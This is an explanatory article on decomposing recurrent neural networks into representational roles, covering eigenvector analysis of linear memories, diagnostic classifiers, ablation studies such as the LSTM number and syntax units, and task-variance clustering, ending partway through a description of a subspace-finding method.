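# Decomposing recurrent neural networks into representational roles

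## What a recurrent network computes, and what it means to give its parts roles

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, one element at a time. After each element, it produces a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which it uses in the next update. The hidden state contains everything the network retains from earlier input. Decomposing the network into representational roles means dividing it into parts (single units, directions in the hidden state, or groups of weights) and working out what each part stores and how the network uses it.

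This practice began before it had a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes how Jeffrey Elman in 1991 projected the hidden states of a small recurrent network onto their main directions of variation, then followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. In the 2010s, researchers inspected individual units and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

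The reasons for assigning roles to a network's parts are mostly practical. If someone knows which part of a language network stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, they can predict that the network will pick the wrong verb form when later words overwrite that part. They can also change the stored value without altering the rest of the memory, and check what else is stored there, such as a customer's name that the network's task doesn't require.

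### The update and its variants

The plainest recurrent network computes

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output, or readout. W holds the recurrent weights, U the input weights and C the readout weights. The function f acts on each hidden unit separately. Common choices are tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (Most networks also add a constant inside f, which can stay out of the equations here.)

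Starting from an empty state, three steps unroll to

h_1 = f(U x_1)

h_2 = f(W f(U x_1) + U x_2)

h_3 = f(W f(W f(U x_1) + U x_2) + U x_3)

The same W and U appear in every line. In an ordinary layered network, each layer has its own weights, so it makes sense to ask what the third layer is for. A recurrent network has no separate weights for the third step, so if a unit behaves differently at step 3 than at step 2, the cause is a different state or input. Without f, the last line would simplify to h_3 = W²U x_1 + W U x_2 + U x_3, a sum with one term per input. The nonlinearity f mixes the inputs, so h_3 can't be separated this way.

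The hidden state is the right object to decompose because it is the network's only store of information about past inputs. As Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025) put it in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, past inputs are irrelevant to future outputs given the present state.

Plain networks have trouble with long gaps. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, explains that this signal fades quickly with distance. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, counters the fading with gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1. It carries a second vector, the cell c_t, alongside the hidden state:

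c_t = F_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + I_t ⊙ c̃_t

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. F_t is the forget gate, I_t is the input gate, and c̃_t is the candidate for new content, which the network computes much as a plain network computes its next state. An output gate O_t then controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state: h_t = O_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). The network computes all three gates from the current input and the previous hidden state. The name "forget gate" is slightly misleading, because a value of 1 keeps the old content and a value of 0 erases it. A unit holds its value as long as its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate stays at 0.

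State-space models go the other way and drop the nonlinearity from the recurrence:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

with output y_t = C_t h_t. In Mamba, the best-known family, A_t is diagonal, so each unit of the state has its own multiplier, and that multiplier depends on the current token. The effect of an input at step s on the output at step t then factors into three matrices, which Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, describes as a write at s (the matrix B_s), a transfer from s to t (the product of the A matrices in between) and a read at t (the matrix C_t).

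A linear state need not be a handicap, because these models place nonlinear blocks between their recurrent layers. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) removed the tanh from the recurrence of such a stack and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, and from 69.9% to 72.2% on images flattened into long sequences.

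### Carrying something and using it

A role has two halves. One is content, what the part carries. The other is effect, what the network uses it for.

Content alone is a weak requirement for representation. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how different fields use the word "representation", places this requirement at the bottom of its scale. At that level, any internal state that depends statistically on something in the world represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. By this standard, every hidden state represents the input history in countless ways, most of which explain nothing about the network's behaviour.

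In 2023, Harding proposed stricter criteria for when a pattern of activity in a language network counts as a representation. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them, the feature must cause the activity (information), and the network must use that information to perform its task (use). Harding adds that the pattern must be able to misrepresent. The definition of a role needs only information and use. Both are relative to a task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this reduces generality, because the same activity may count as a representation for one task and not for another. For recurrent networks, the loss of generality seems worth accepting, since someone who wants to predict failures wants to predict them on some task, and a part can matter a great deal for one task and not at all for another.

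In practice, a direction in a network's hidden state can carry information about a task variable without having any distinctive effect when removed. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a recurrent network that solves puzzles with two coupled hidden states. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take the hidden state as input, and recovered many task variables from both states on Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Removing the directions that the probes had found had about as little effect as removing random directions, while interventions on a whole state had a much larger effect. The network may not use those variables, or it may hold further copies of them elsewhere in the state.

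*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between all the information a decoder could extract and the information that later computation extracts. It recommends that researchers link each variable they find to a downstream state or behaviour. It also cites a precedent from the human visual system, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the system, but only some of those regions predict how people categorise.

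All this assumes that we have already chosen which parts to study. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis will fail if it starts from the wrong units, and even methods that assume very little must assume something about which components to study. Studying a recurrent network one hidden unit at a time, the obvious choice, can fail badly even when the network is doing something very simple.

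### Two memories in two units

Take a linear network that stores two quantities. Memory a keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and memory b keeps 0.5. An engineer would give each memory its own unit, but training has no reason to. Suppose the units instead hold

u1 = (a + b)/√2

u2 = (a − b)/√2

We can find the recurrent weights by solving for the memories, a = (u1 + u2)/√2 and b = (u1 − u2)/√2, letting each decay, and converting back. The new u1 is (0.9a + 0.5b)/√2, which equals 0.7 u1 + 0.2 u2. The new u2 is 0.2 u1 + 0.7 u2. So the recurrent matrix has the rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7).

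Neither 0.9 nor 0.5 appears in it. Read one unit at a time, it seems to describe two interchangeable units, each with moderate memory and a little leakage into the other.

Suppose an experimenter removes unit 1 when a = 4 and b = 2, so that the units hold about 4.24 and 1.41. Setting unit 1 to zero and converting back gives a = 1 and b = −1, so both memories are wrong. If the experimenter holds unit 1 at zero on every step, unit 2 keeps 0.7 of its value per step, a rate that belonged to neither memory. The ablation has then produced a new behaviour as well as destroying two old ones. Removing unit 2 also disrupts both memories, so the experimenter can conclude only that each unit "serves both functions", which is true but unhelpful.

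The eigenvectors of the matrix solve the problem. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 0.9 and (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 0.5. The state's component along the first direction is (u1 + u2)/√2, which is a, and its component along the second is b. Subtracting the component along (1, 1)/√2 sets a to zero permanently but leaves b at 2, and b continues to halve at each step.

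The same change of coordinates works for any linear state of n units whose recurrent matrix has n independent eigenvectors. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to rewrite a dense linear layer so that each unit depends on one recurrent value instead of n. The eigenvectors are perpendicular here, but they need not be. When they are not, a memory can be removed cleanly by changing to eigenvector coordinates, setting that memory's coordinate to zero and changing back. Subtracting a perpendicular projection would also remove part of the other memories.

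The eigenvalues may also be complex. *ParaRNN* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a real eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size gives exponential decay, while a complex pair gives a fading oscillation that rotates within a plane. No real-valued change of coordinates divides that plane further. Complex pairs are the usual case. If the recurrent weights of a network with n units are independent draws from a normal distribution, the paper shows that the probability of all n eigenvalues being real is at most 1/2^(n(n−1)/4), which for ten units is about one in six million. So the smallest natural part of a linear state is often a pair of directions.

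If a and b had both decayed by 0.9, the recurrent matrix would have been 0.9 times the identity, and every direction would have been an eigenvector. The recurrence alone cannot separate memories that fade at the same rate, so one also has to look at what writes to them and what reads from them.

### Which coordinates a network leaves open

A network with a and b in separate units gives the same outputs on every input as one with u1 and u2, provided the input and readout weights match the coordinates. More generally, the matrices A, B and C of a linear state can be replaced with PAP⁻¹, PB and CP⁻¹ for any invertible matrix P. The new state is P times the old one, but each P cancels with a P⁻¹ before the output, so no test on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two versions. For fixed matrices, *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) gives the short proof that the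 outputs match, and Rochau proves it for matrices that change with the input.

P has to stay the same from step to step, because otherwise whether a memory decays would depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, dividing memory a by 0.9^t makes it appear never to fade, and the readout weights shrink instead. Rochau shows that any linear state with invertible updates can be written in time-varying coordinates like these, where the transfer leaves the state unchanged and all the change is in the writes and reads.

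A nonlinearity removes most of this freedom. For a matrix M to pass through f, applying M before f must have the same result as applying some matrix after it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices qualify:

| Function applied to each unit | Changes of coordinates that pass through it |
|---|---|
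| None (linear) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and rescaling each by a positive factor |
| Sigmoid | Reordering the units |

For tanh, one can also flip a unit's sign, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Rescaling passes through ReLU because doubling a number before cutting off negatives is the same as doubling it afterwards, but rotation does not. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the sum-and-difference coordinates of the two-memory example, the same vector is (0, √2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so converting back gives (1, −1) instead. A recurrent network would repeat that discrepancy at every step. This is why Cai and colleagues, who also move a change of basis through a recurrent network's activation function, call the step an approximation unless the function is linear.

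The table holds in general, but particular networks can have more freedom. A ReLU unit whose input is positive on all the data passes that input through unchanged, so a group of such units behaves like a linear state and can be rotated.

There is therefore more reason to interpret single units where a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on image networks by counting the units that each matched a single human concept. In a standard network with ReLU on the layer they studied, the count fell as they rotated the coordinates away from the units. It did not fall in a version without that ReLU, and it rose in another network without it. The models without the ReLU also had far fewer matching units before any rotation. These networks are not recurrent, but the argument about f also applies to recurrent ones. LSTM gates have a similar effect because they multiply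 each unit separately.

The nonlinearity makes the unit axes special, but it does not force a network to put one variable on each axis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that the parts of a network that correspond to steps of an algorithm are generally not neurons, or even sets of neurons, and can be identified only after a translation such as a rotation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports recurrent networks with separable functions that are "rotated off the coordinate axes".

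In a state-space model the state is linear, but a diagonal A_t still singles out individual units, because units with different multipliers cannot be mixed without making A_t non-diagonal. Each unit's scale is still arbitrary. Zattra and colleagues use this to save parameters in a related model by fixing all the input weights at 1 and letting the readout weights compensate. A large activation in such a unit is therefore evidence of importance only after it is multiplied by the unit's readout weight. In Mamba 2, all the units in a block share one multiplier, so the equal-decay problem returns and the recurrence does not single out any direction within the block.

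When the update matrix changes with the input, one set of coordinates has to work for all the matrices. Rochau gives the condition that each matrix must be diagonalisable and every pair must give the same product in either order. Mamba 1 to 3 meet this condition, but DeltaNet and RWKV-7, two other recurrent designs for language models, generally do not. Each DeltaNet update partly erases the state along a direction set by the current token. The order of erasure matters when two of these directions are neither parallel nor perpendicular, and the state then has no fixed division into independent memories.

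### The same part at different steps

Even in good coordinates, a part can act along more than one route. It can affect the output now, through the readout, or affect later states and reach the output through them. Return to the two-memory network and suppose the output is simply u2. Add 1 to a unit at some step, and the output changes by these amounts:

| Steps later | After adding 1 to unit 1 | After adding 1 to unit 2 |
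|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Removing unit 1 at the final step has no effect on the output, so someone may call the unit idle. Removing it three steps earlier has nearly as much effect as removing unit 2, and ten steps earlier the two effects are almost indistinguishable. The effect changes, even though the weights stay the same, because the number of passes through W between the removal and the output changes.

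In a linear network with fixed weights, one can compute this table once, but with a nonlinearity it depends on the data. For a single unit with recurrent weight λ, the influence of one state on the next is λ times the slope of f at that step. Cai and colleagues note that the slope may preserve the decay, speed up forgetting or erase the memory. A ReLU unit has slope zero when its input is negative, so nothing passes through it on that step, but with different data the slope may be nonzero.

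Layered networks show a comparable shift in role between layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions with ones from another image flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Each of those layers has its own weights, whereas a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so any such change of role has to come from its state, input and gates.

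An LSTM can store information for several words before using it. Suppose a unit's cell stores that the subject is plural, with its forget gate open and its output gate shut until the verb is due. Until then, a probe on the cell finds the plural, but the unit's hidden value is zero, so removing that value changes nothing. Erasing the cell's value at any of those words makes the network produce a singular verb.

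## Labelling single units by what they respond to

In 2019, researchers found a unit in a trained language network that stores a plural subject until the verb arrives, much like the imagined LSTM unit above. They found it by going through the hidden units one at a time. The general procedure has five steps:

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record the unit over many sequences | When its value rises, falls or holds steady | What causes the changes |
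| Find what the value tracks | A match with some variable, such as sentence length | Whether it really tracks another variable that goes along with this one in the data |
| Propose a label | What the unit should do on new inputs | Whether it does |
| Check the label on new data | Whether the match holds when the variable and its usual companions come apart | Whether the network uses the unit |
| Ablate the unit | Whether the task suffers without it | What the unit stores, and whether other units hold copies |

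The procedure works on any recurrent network, including one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, but the best-known early cases come from language. In some of those cases, researchers labelled units using only the first three steps.

### Looking for patterns in recorded activity

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in two texts, *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and source code from the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They coloured the text according to the value of a single cell. One cell's value was high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the line ended. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. Others responded to comments in the code, or activated more strongly as the indentation deepened.

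The quote cell stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter stretches of text and then generalise to longer ones.

They did not remove any of these cells, so the evidence that the network uses them is indirect. Lines in their copy of *War and Peace* break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted the breaks much better than a model that saw only the previous 20 characters. The network must therefore keep some record of its position in the line, but it may not rely on the line-length cell for this. The quote cell's label is also open to doubt, because quotation marks in a novel mostly enclose speech, and a cell that tracked conversational wording would look much the same. Testing the cell on narration placed in quotation marks would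 distinguish the two explanations.

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, made the inspection more systematic by listing the phrases that activated each unit most strongly. They studied a network that reads image captions along two pathways, one predicting the next word and the other predicting features of the picture. Both pathways use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTMs and have no separate cell. The list for one unit in the picture pathway was full of phrases about laptops, cables and camera parts. A unit in the word pathway responded to a word for a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving".

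A list of words was not enough to describe some units. The activation of one unit in the picture pathway rose a little at "broccoli", fell over the next two words, rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". The phrases that activated it most all contained several foods, so "food that accompanies another food" would be a better label than "food".

To find units with a grammatical role, Kádár and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each word's function in the sentence. Its inputs were the hidden units and the nearby word combinations, so a unit could get a large weight only if it added information that those words did not provide. Even so, some of the units they found seemed to respond to particular words. For example, one unit that helped to predict possessives was most active at "his", "her" and "their".

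The lists depend on the paper's stated assumption that high activation indicates importance. This assumption ignores the unit's readout weight. A unit may also store its information as a negative number, in which case a list of its highest values shows the wrong sentences.

Another way to summarise a unit is to measure how much each word changes it. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, define the response to a word as

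Δh_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

and average it over the word's occurrences, because the same word can change the state differently depending on what came before. This gives a number for every pair of unit and word. They then cluster the units and the words together, so that a group of units appears beside the words that move it most. They turned to groups because a typical word changed almost every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to many words.

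This expected response measures how words change a unit's value better than it measures what the unit stores. A unit that holds its value steady over five words has a response of zero to each of them, even if that value determines the next output. Averaging can also hide a unit's response to a word that raises its value in one context and lowers it in another.

### Reading a variable with a classifier

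Plots and lists can miss information that several units hold jointly. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) ran into this problem with a GRU of only 15 units. They trained it to read bracketed sums such as (10 − (5 + 3)) one symbol at a time and give the answer. Two units changed sharply when the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, but the output weights showed that one of them hardly affected the answer. Another unit responded to minus signs and seemed to have other functions too.

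Their solution was the diagnostic classifier, another name for a probe. The researcher first works out what value the variable should have at every step if a hypothesis about the network is right. The classifier then learns to predict those values from the recorded states, and its accuracy on new sequences measures how well the states fit the hypothesis.

Hupkes and colleagues compared two strategies a network could use to evaluate arithmetic expressions. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, so after reading "(5 − ((2 − 3)" the network should hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total, so the network should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the values that linear classifiers read from the state had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative strategy's values and 0.52 with the recursive strategy's.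 The cumulative readings changed gradually where a running total should jump, and they were poor when the brackets nested to the right. Still, the gap between two equally simple classifiers on the same states is more informative than one high score.

A classifier may be able to read a variable from the network's state that the network doesn't use. In the two-memory network, a linear classifier can recover memory b exactly even if the output depends only on memory a. A flexible classifier can also compute a variable that the network never computed. For example, if the state stores the numbers in a sum, the classifier could learn to add them. Restricting the classifier to linear functions reduces this risk. As a further check, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the control task, in which the classifier has to predict labels that the network cannot be representing, such as random ones. If it succeeds,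 its success on the real variable is weak evidence that the network represents that variable. But as Hupkes points out, success on the control task shows only that the classifier could have computed the variable itself, not that it did.

A more direct test is to change the state the classifier reads and see whether the network's output changes. Hupkes did this with an LSTM language network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. Classifiers learned to read from the network's state whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. Just after the network had processed the subject of a sentence, Hupkes shifted the state slightly to move the classifiers' answers towards the correct one, then let the network continue. The network then gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.0%, while its word predictions overall barely changed. This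 shows that the network uses some of the information the classifiers read. The method can't be used to repair a network, because the experimenter has to know the right answer to choose the shift.

### The sentiment unit

A classifier can also help identify a single unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character). They then trained a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones from the network's final cell state, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights towards zero. When they inspected the weights, they found one unit that corresponded directly to sentiment.

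A single threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of film reviews from the website IMDB correctly, while a classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. This one unit is therefore nearly enough for reading sentiment. Radford and colleagues take the result to suggest that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment, which slightly overstates it, because the other 4,095 units might also do well on their own.

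They also tested the unit's effect by holding it at 1 or −1 on every step while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were positive or negative to match, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences, possibly because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. This evidence consists of sample reviews with no measured success rate, but it is stronger than any available for the quote cell.

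It is still unclear why sentiment ended up in one unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates, which multiply each unit separately, may make the network more likely to represent a variable in a single unit.

### The number units and the syntax unit

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took the procedure furthest. They used the same Wikipedia network as Hupkes, with two layers of 650 units. In their agreement task, the network receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and is correct if it assigns a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". Guessing would score 50%. They wrote templates for several sentence structures and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

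They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. Some of the results are below, in per cent correct. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
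| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

Removing unit 776 seriously impaired the network only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. This double dissociation makes it unlikely that either removal simply damages the network in general. In the two-memory network, by contrast, removing either unit disrupted both memories. The plural unit matters even when both nouns are plural, whereas the singular unit matters mainly when the nouns differ. Hupkes suggests that the singular may be the network's default.

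The gates show how the singular unit, 988, works during "the boy near the cars greets":

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears the old content. The input gate opens and lets a negative value into the cell.
2. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "cars" cannot overwrite the stored value.
3. At the last word before the verb, the output gate opens and the value reaches the hidden state, from which the network predicts the verb.

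With a plural subject, the input gate of unit 988 stays shut and unit 776 goes through the same sequence. The one exception to this scheme is that, just after the subject, the input gate has dropped but not fully closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

Unit 988's outgoing weights to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative stored value raises the scores of those forms. Its weights to plural forms are clearly separate from these. Two arbitrarily chosen comparison units showed no such separation. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their key findings in networks trained from other random starting points.

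No single ablation affected the easy sentences much, so the network had to be storing number somewhere else too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity, at the subject, of all units except 776 and 988. They then applied it to later words in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. It worked for a few words but was consistently wrong at the second noun, because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Ten units in the second layer behaved this way. Removing all ten harmed performance on easy sentences more than removing random sets of the same size.

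Ablating units one at a time had missed these ten. Testing every pair would take 844,350 ablations, and testing every set of ten is infeasible. A classifier can narrow the search to a candidate group, and ablating that group can then test whether the network depends on it.

The number units also need a signal that controls when they store and release information. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it by training a linear model on the hidden units' activity to predict how many phrases are still open at each word, a measure of syntactic depth. They chose test words for which depth did not simply increase with position, so that a unit that only counted words would not appear to track depth. The hidden units together explained 85% of the variation in depth. Unit 1150 had one of the highest weights. Its activity rose from the subject to its verb and dropped immediately afterwards, even when a relative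 clause put another verb in between.

Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the number units. Its weights to their forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below. So while unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, the number units can update.

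The case for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Removing it alone did not reduce the network's accuracy to chance. Removing all the syntax units together did reduce accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, but most of the other syntax units had no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

Even well-supported labels may not predict when the network fails. Hupkes compared sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" that the network got right with ones it got wrong, and the number units behaved almost identically in both. They held the correct number even when the network made an error, which probably came from conflicting information elsewhere, such as in the units that track the latest noun. On more varied sentences from Wikipedia, the number units did behave differently before errors, mainly in their forget and output gates.

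### How far to trust a label

A common objection is that researchers display a few striking units and say little about the rest. None of these papers reports what share of all units it could label, but two allow a rough count. Lakretz and colleagues assign specific functions to 13 of 1,300 units, or 1%: the two long-range number units, the ten short-range ones and unit 1150. Radford and colleagues label one of 4,096. Karpathy and colleagues give examples without a total, as do Kádár and colleagues. The two counts come from searches for the units behind one kind of behaviour, so the remaining units may have other functions.

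The objection has less force against Lakretz and colleagues, because they ablated every unit and the two number units stood out from all the others. Kádár and colleagues also have one result that doesn't depend on selecting units, although it describes the whole population and doesn't label individual units. They measured how much could be learned from each unit's activation about the surrounding words and about their grammatical relations, then compared the medians for the two pathways. Units in the word pathway were more closely tied to grammar than those in the picture pathway.

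Labels also depend on which examples researchers inspect. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a unit that researchers had labelled "horse racing". When they generated new contexts for it, they found that it responded to racing in general. Ablation results depend on the examples too. On a test set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Someone who used only those sentences could have missed the singular unit's role.

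*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) reports that researchers most often check the units a method finds by training a classifier on those units alone and measuring how well it predicts the variable. This retests what information the units carry but does not show whether the network uses it. The paper also notes that the field has no benchmark for comparing the methods.

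The hardest problem for single-unit labels in a recurrent network is that a unit's function may change during a sequence. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units each. In one task, the network watched a moving block and, after a delay, had to report its size, direction and brightness. For each property, they looked for the units carrying information that linked the input to the final answer and was absent from the remaining units. They repeated the measurement at every step after the input ended.

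Setting the units for one property to zero harmed reports of that property most, but it usually harmed reports of other properties too, because units often carried several at once. In some networks, the information also moved from one set of units to another during the delay, when no new input was arriving, so a unit's label is correct only for particular steps.

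## Dividing a network whose units are not specialised

Many units in the networks of Hintze and colleagues responded to several variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. When most units have mixed selectivity, the label for a single unit has to list several variables. The network may still have separable parts, but they will be groups of units, directions in activation space that involve many units, or sets of weights.

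### Clusters of units that serve the same tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues looked for groups of units in a recurrent network of 256 units, which they had trained on 20 short tasks, most of them taken from animal experiments. In most tasks, the network receives one or two stimuli, each with a direction, and must output a direction. The correct output is the direction of the stimulus in the Go task and the opposite direction in the Anti task. In DM1, a decision-making task, the network receives two stimuli and must output the direction of the stronger one. A separate input indicates the current task at every step.

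For each unit and task, they computed the task variance, which is the variance of the unit's activity across the task's different stimuli. The fractional task variance (FTV) then compares two tasks, A and B:

FTV_i(A, B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B))

TV_i(A) is the task variance of unit i in task A. Each unit gets a score that compares its variance in tasks A and B. A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. A unit with a variance of 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B scores 0.8. The score does not depend on what the unit encodes, so two units that prefer opposite directions can have the same score. It also misses any unit that helps with a task by holding a constant value, because a constant has no variance.

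Yang and colleagues grouped the units by their task variances on all 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters in one example network. They then removed each cluster in turn by setting its outgoing weights to zero. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks. Two others were specialised for decisions about stimuli, one for each of the network's two input channels. The clusters mostly matched processes shared by several tasks rather than single tasks.

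The clearest test used a pair of tasks in which both channels show stimuli and the network has to ignore one of them. One group of units was active mainly when the first channel was relevant, another when the second was, and a third in both cases. Without the first group, the network failed the task that depends on the first channel but still performed the other decision tasks. Without the third group, it did badly on all the decision tasks. The weights help to explain this division, because the first group receives strong input from the first channel and is silenced through negative weights by the cue for the second-channel task.

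Later work extended these tests. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* computed fractional task variance in 20 networks trained on economic decisions and silenced shared and specialised clusters in one of them. It counted completed trials separately from correct choices to distinguish poor choices from a failure to choose. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also ran the reverse test, leaving one cluster active and cutting off the rest to see whether that cluster could perform a task alone. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, removing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, which rely on the same pattern of movement in the hidden state.

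### Why tanh networks seemed to have no parts

Yang and colleagues also trained 256 networks with different settings and counted the clusters in those that learned every task. The number of clusters depended most on the function applied to each unit. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or a rectified tanh had two, the fewest the clustering method could return. Rectified tanh, like ReLU, is never negative, so the difference probably comes from the upper limit that both tanh functions place on a unit's activity. Yang and colleagues did not know why this limit matters.

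In the tanh networks, the scores for Anti and DM1 formed a single narrow peak, meaning that most units took part about equally in both tasks, so there were no specialised groups to remove. For networks like these, Yang and colleagues suggested studying how the state of the whole network changes over time instead.

Units had more mixed selectivity when networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks. Mixed selectivity may therefore reflect how a network learned its tasks as well as what the tasks require.

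A network's functions can be separable even when its units have mixed selectivity, as in the two-memory network. Yang and colleagues similarly argued that linearly mixing the activity of their clustered networks would hide the clusters but preserve the way the networks combine task components. A tanh network might therefore have parts that can't be seen by examining its units individually.

### Finding a subspace for each task

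To look for such parts, Saha and colleagues trained new 256-unit networks, some with softplus and some with tanh, on 11 of the tasks. Every network scored above 95% on every task. As before, more of the softplus units were specialised. On the pair Anti and DM1, the share was 74%, compared with 30% of the tanh units. A unit counted as specialised if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task was more than three times its variance in the other.

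Their method changes the coordinates of the hidden state h with a matrix Q and divides the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first block is meant to serve task A and the second task B. The third, the residual, takes everything else. Q can come from three families, each of which contains the one before:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
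- A rotation (QᵀQ = I) allows blocks that cut across the units, but their directions have to be perpendicular.
- A bounded invertible map also allows directions at other angles. The bound is on the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that Q stretches any direction, and it prevents extreme distortions.

Separating the two memories in the earlier example required a rotation, and would have required a more general invertible map if their directions had not been perpendicular. The most restricted family of maps that separates the network's functions therefore gives some information about how the network arranges them.

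The procedure runs as follows:

1. Record hidden states while the network performs tasks A and B.
2. Rank the units by fractional task variance. Those most specialised for A form the first block to begin with, and those most specialised for B form the second. The search for an invertible map starts from the best rotation.
3. Train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, so that each block alone is enough to produce the right answers to its own task.
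4. Every 100 rounds of training, estimate how selective the blocks are, and keep the best version so far.
5. Run the full network on 500 new trials of each task. At every step, compute z, set block A to zero, convert back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. Then do the same for block B.

The quantity minimised in the third step is

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ L_reg

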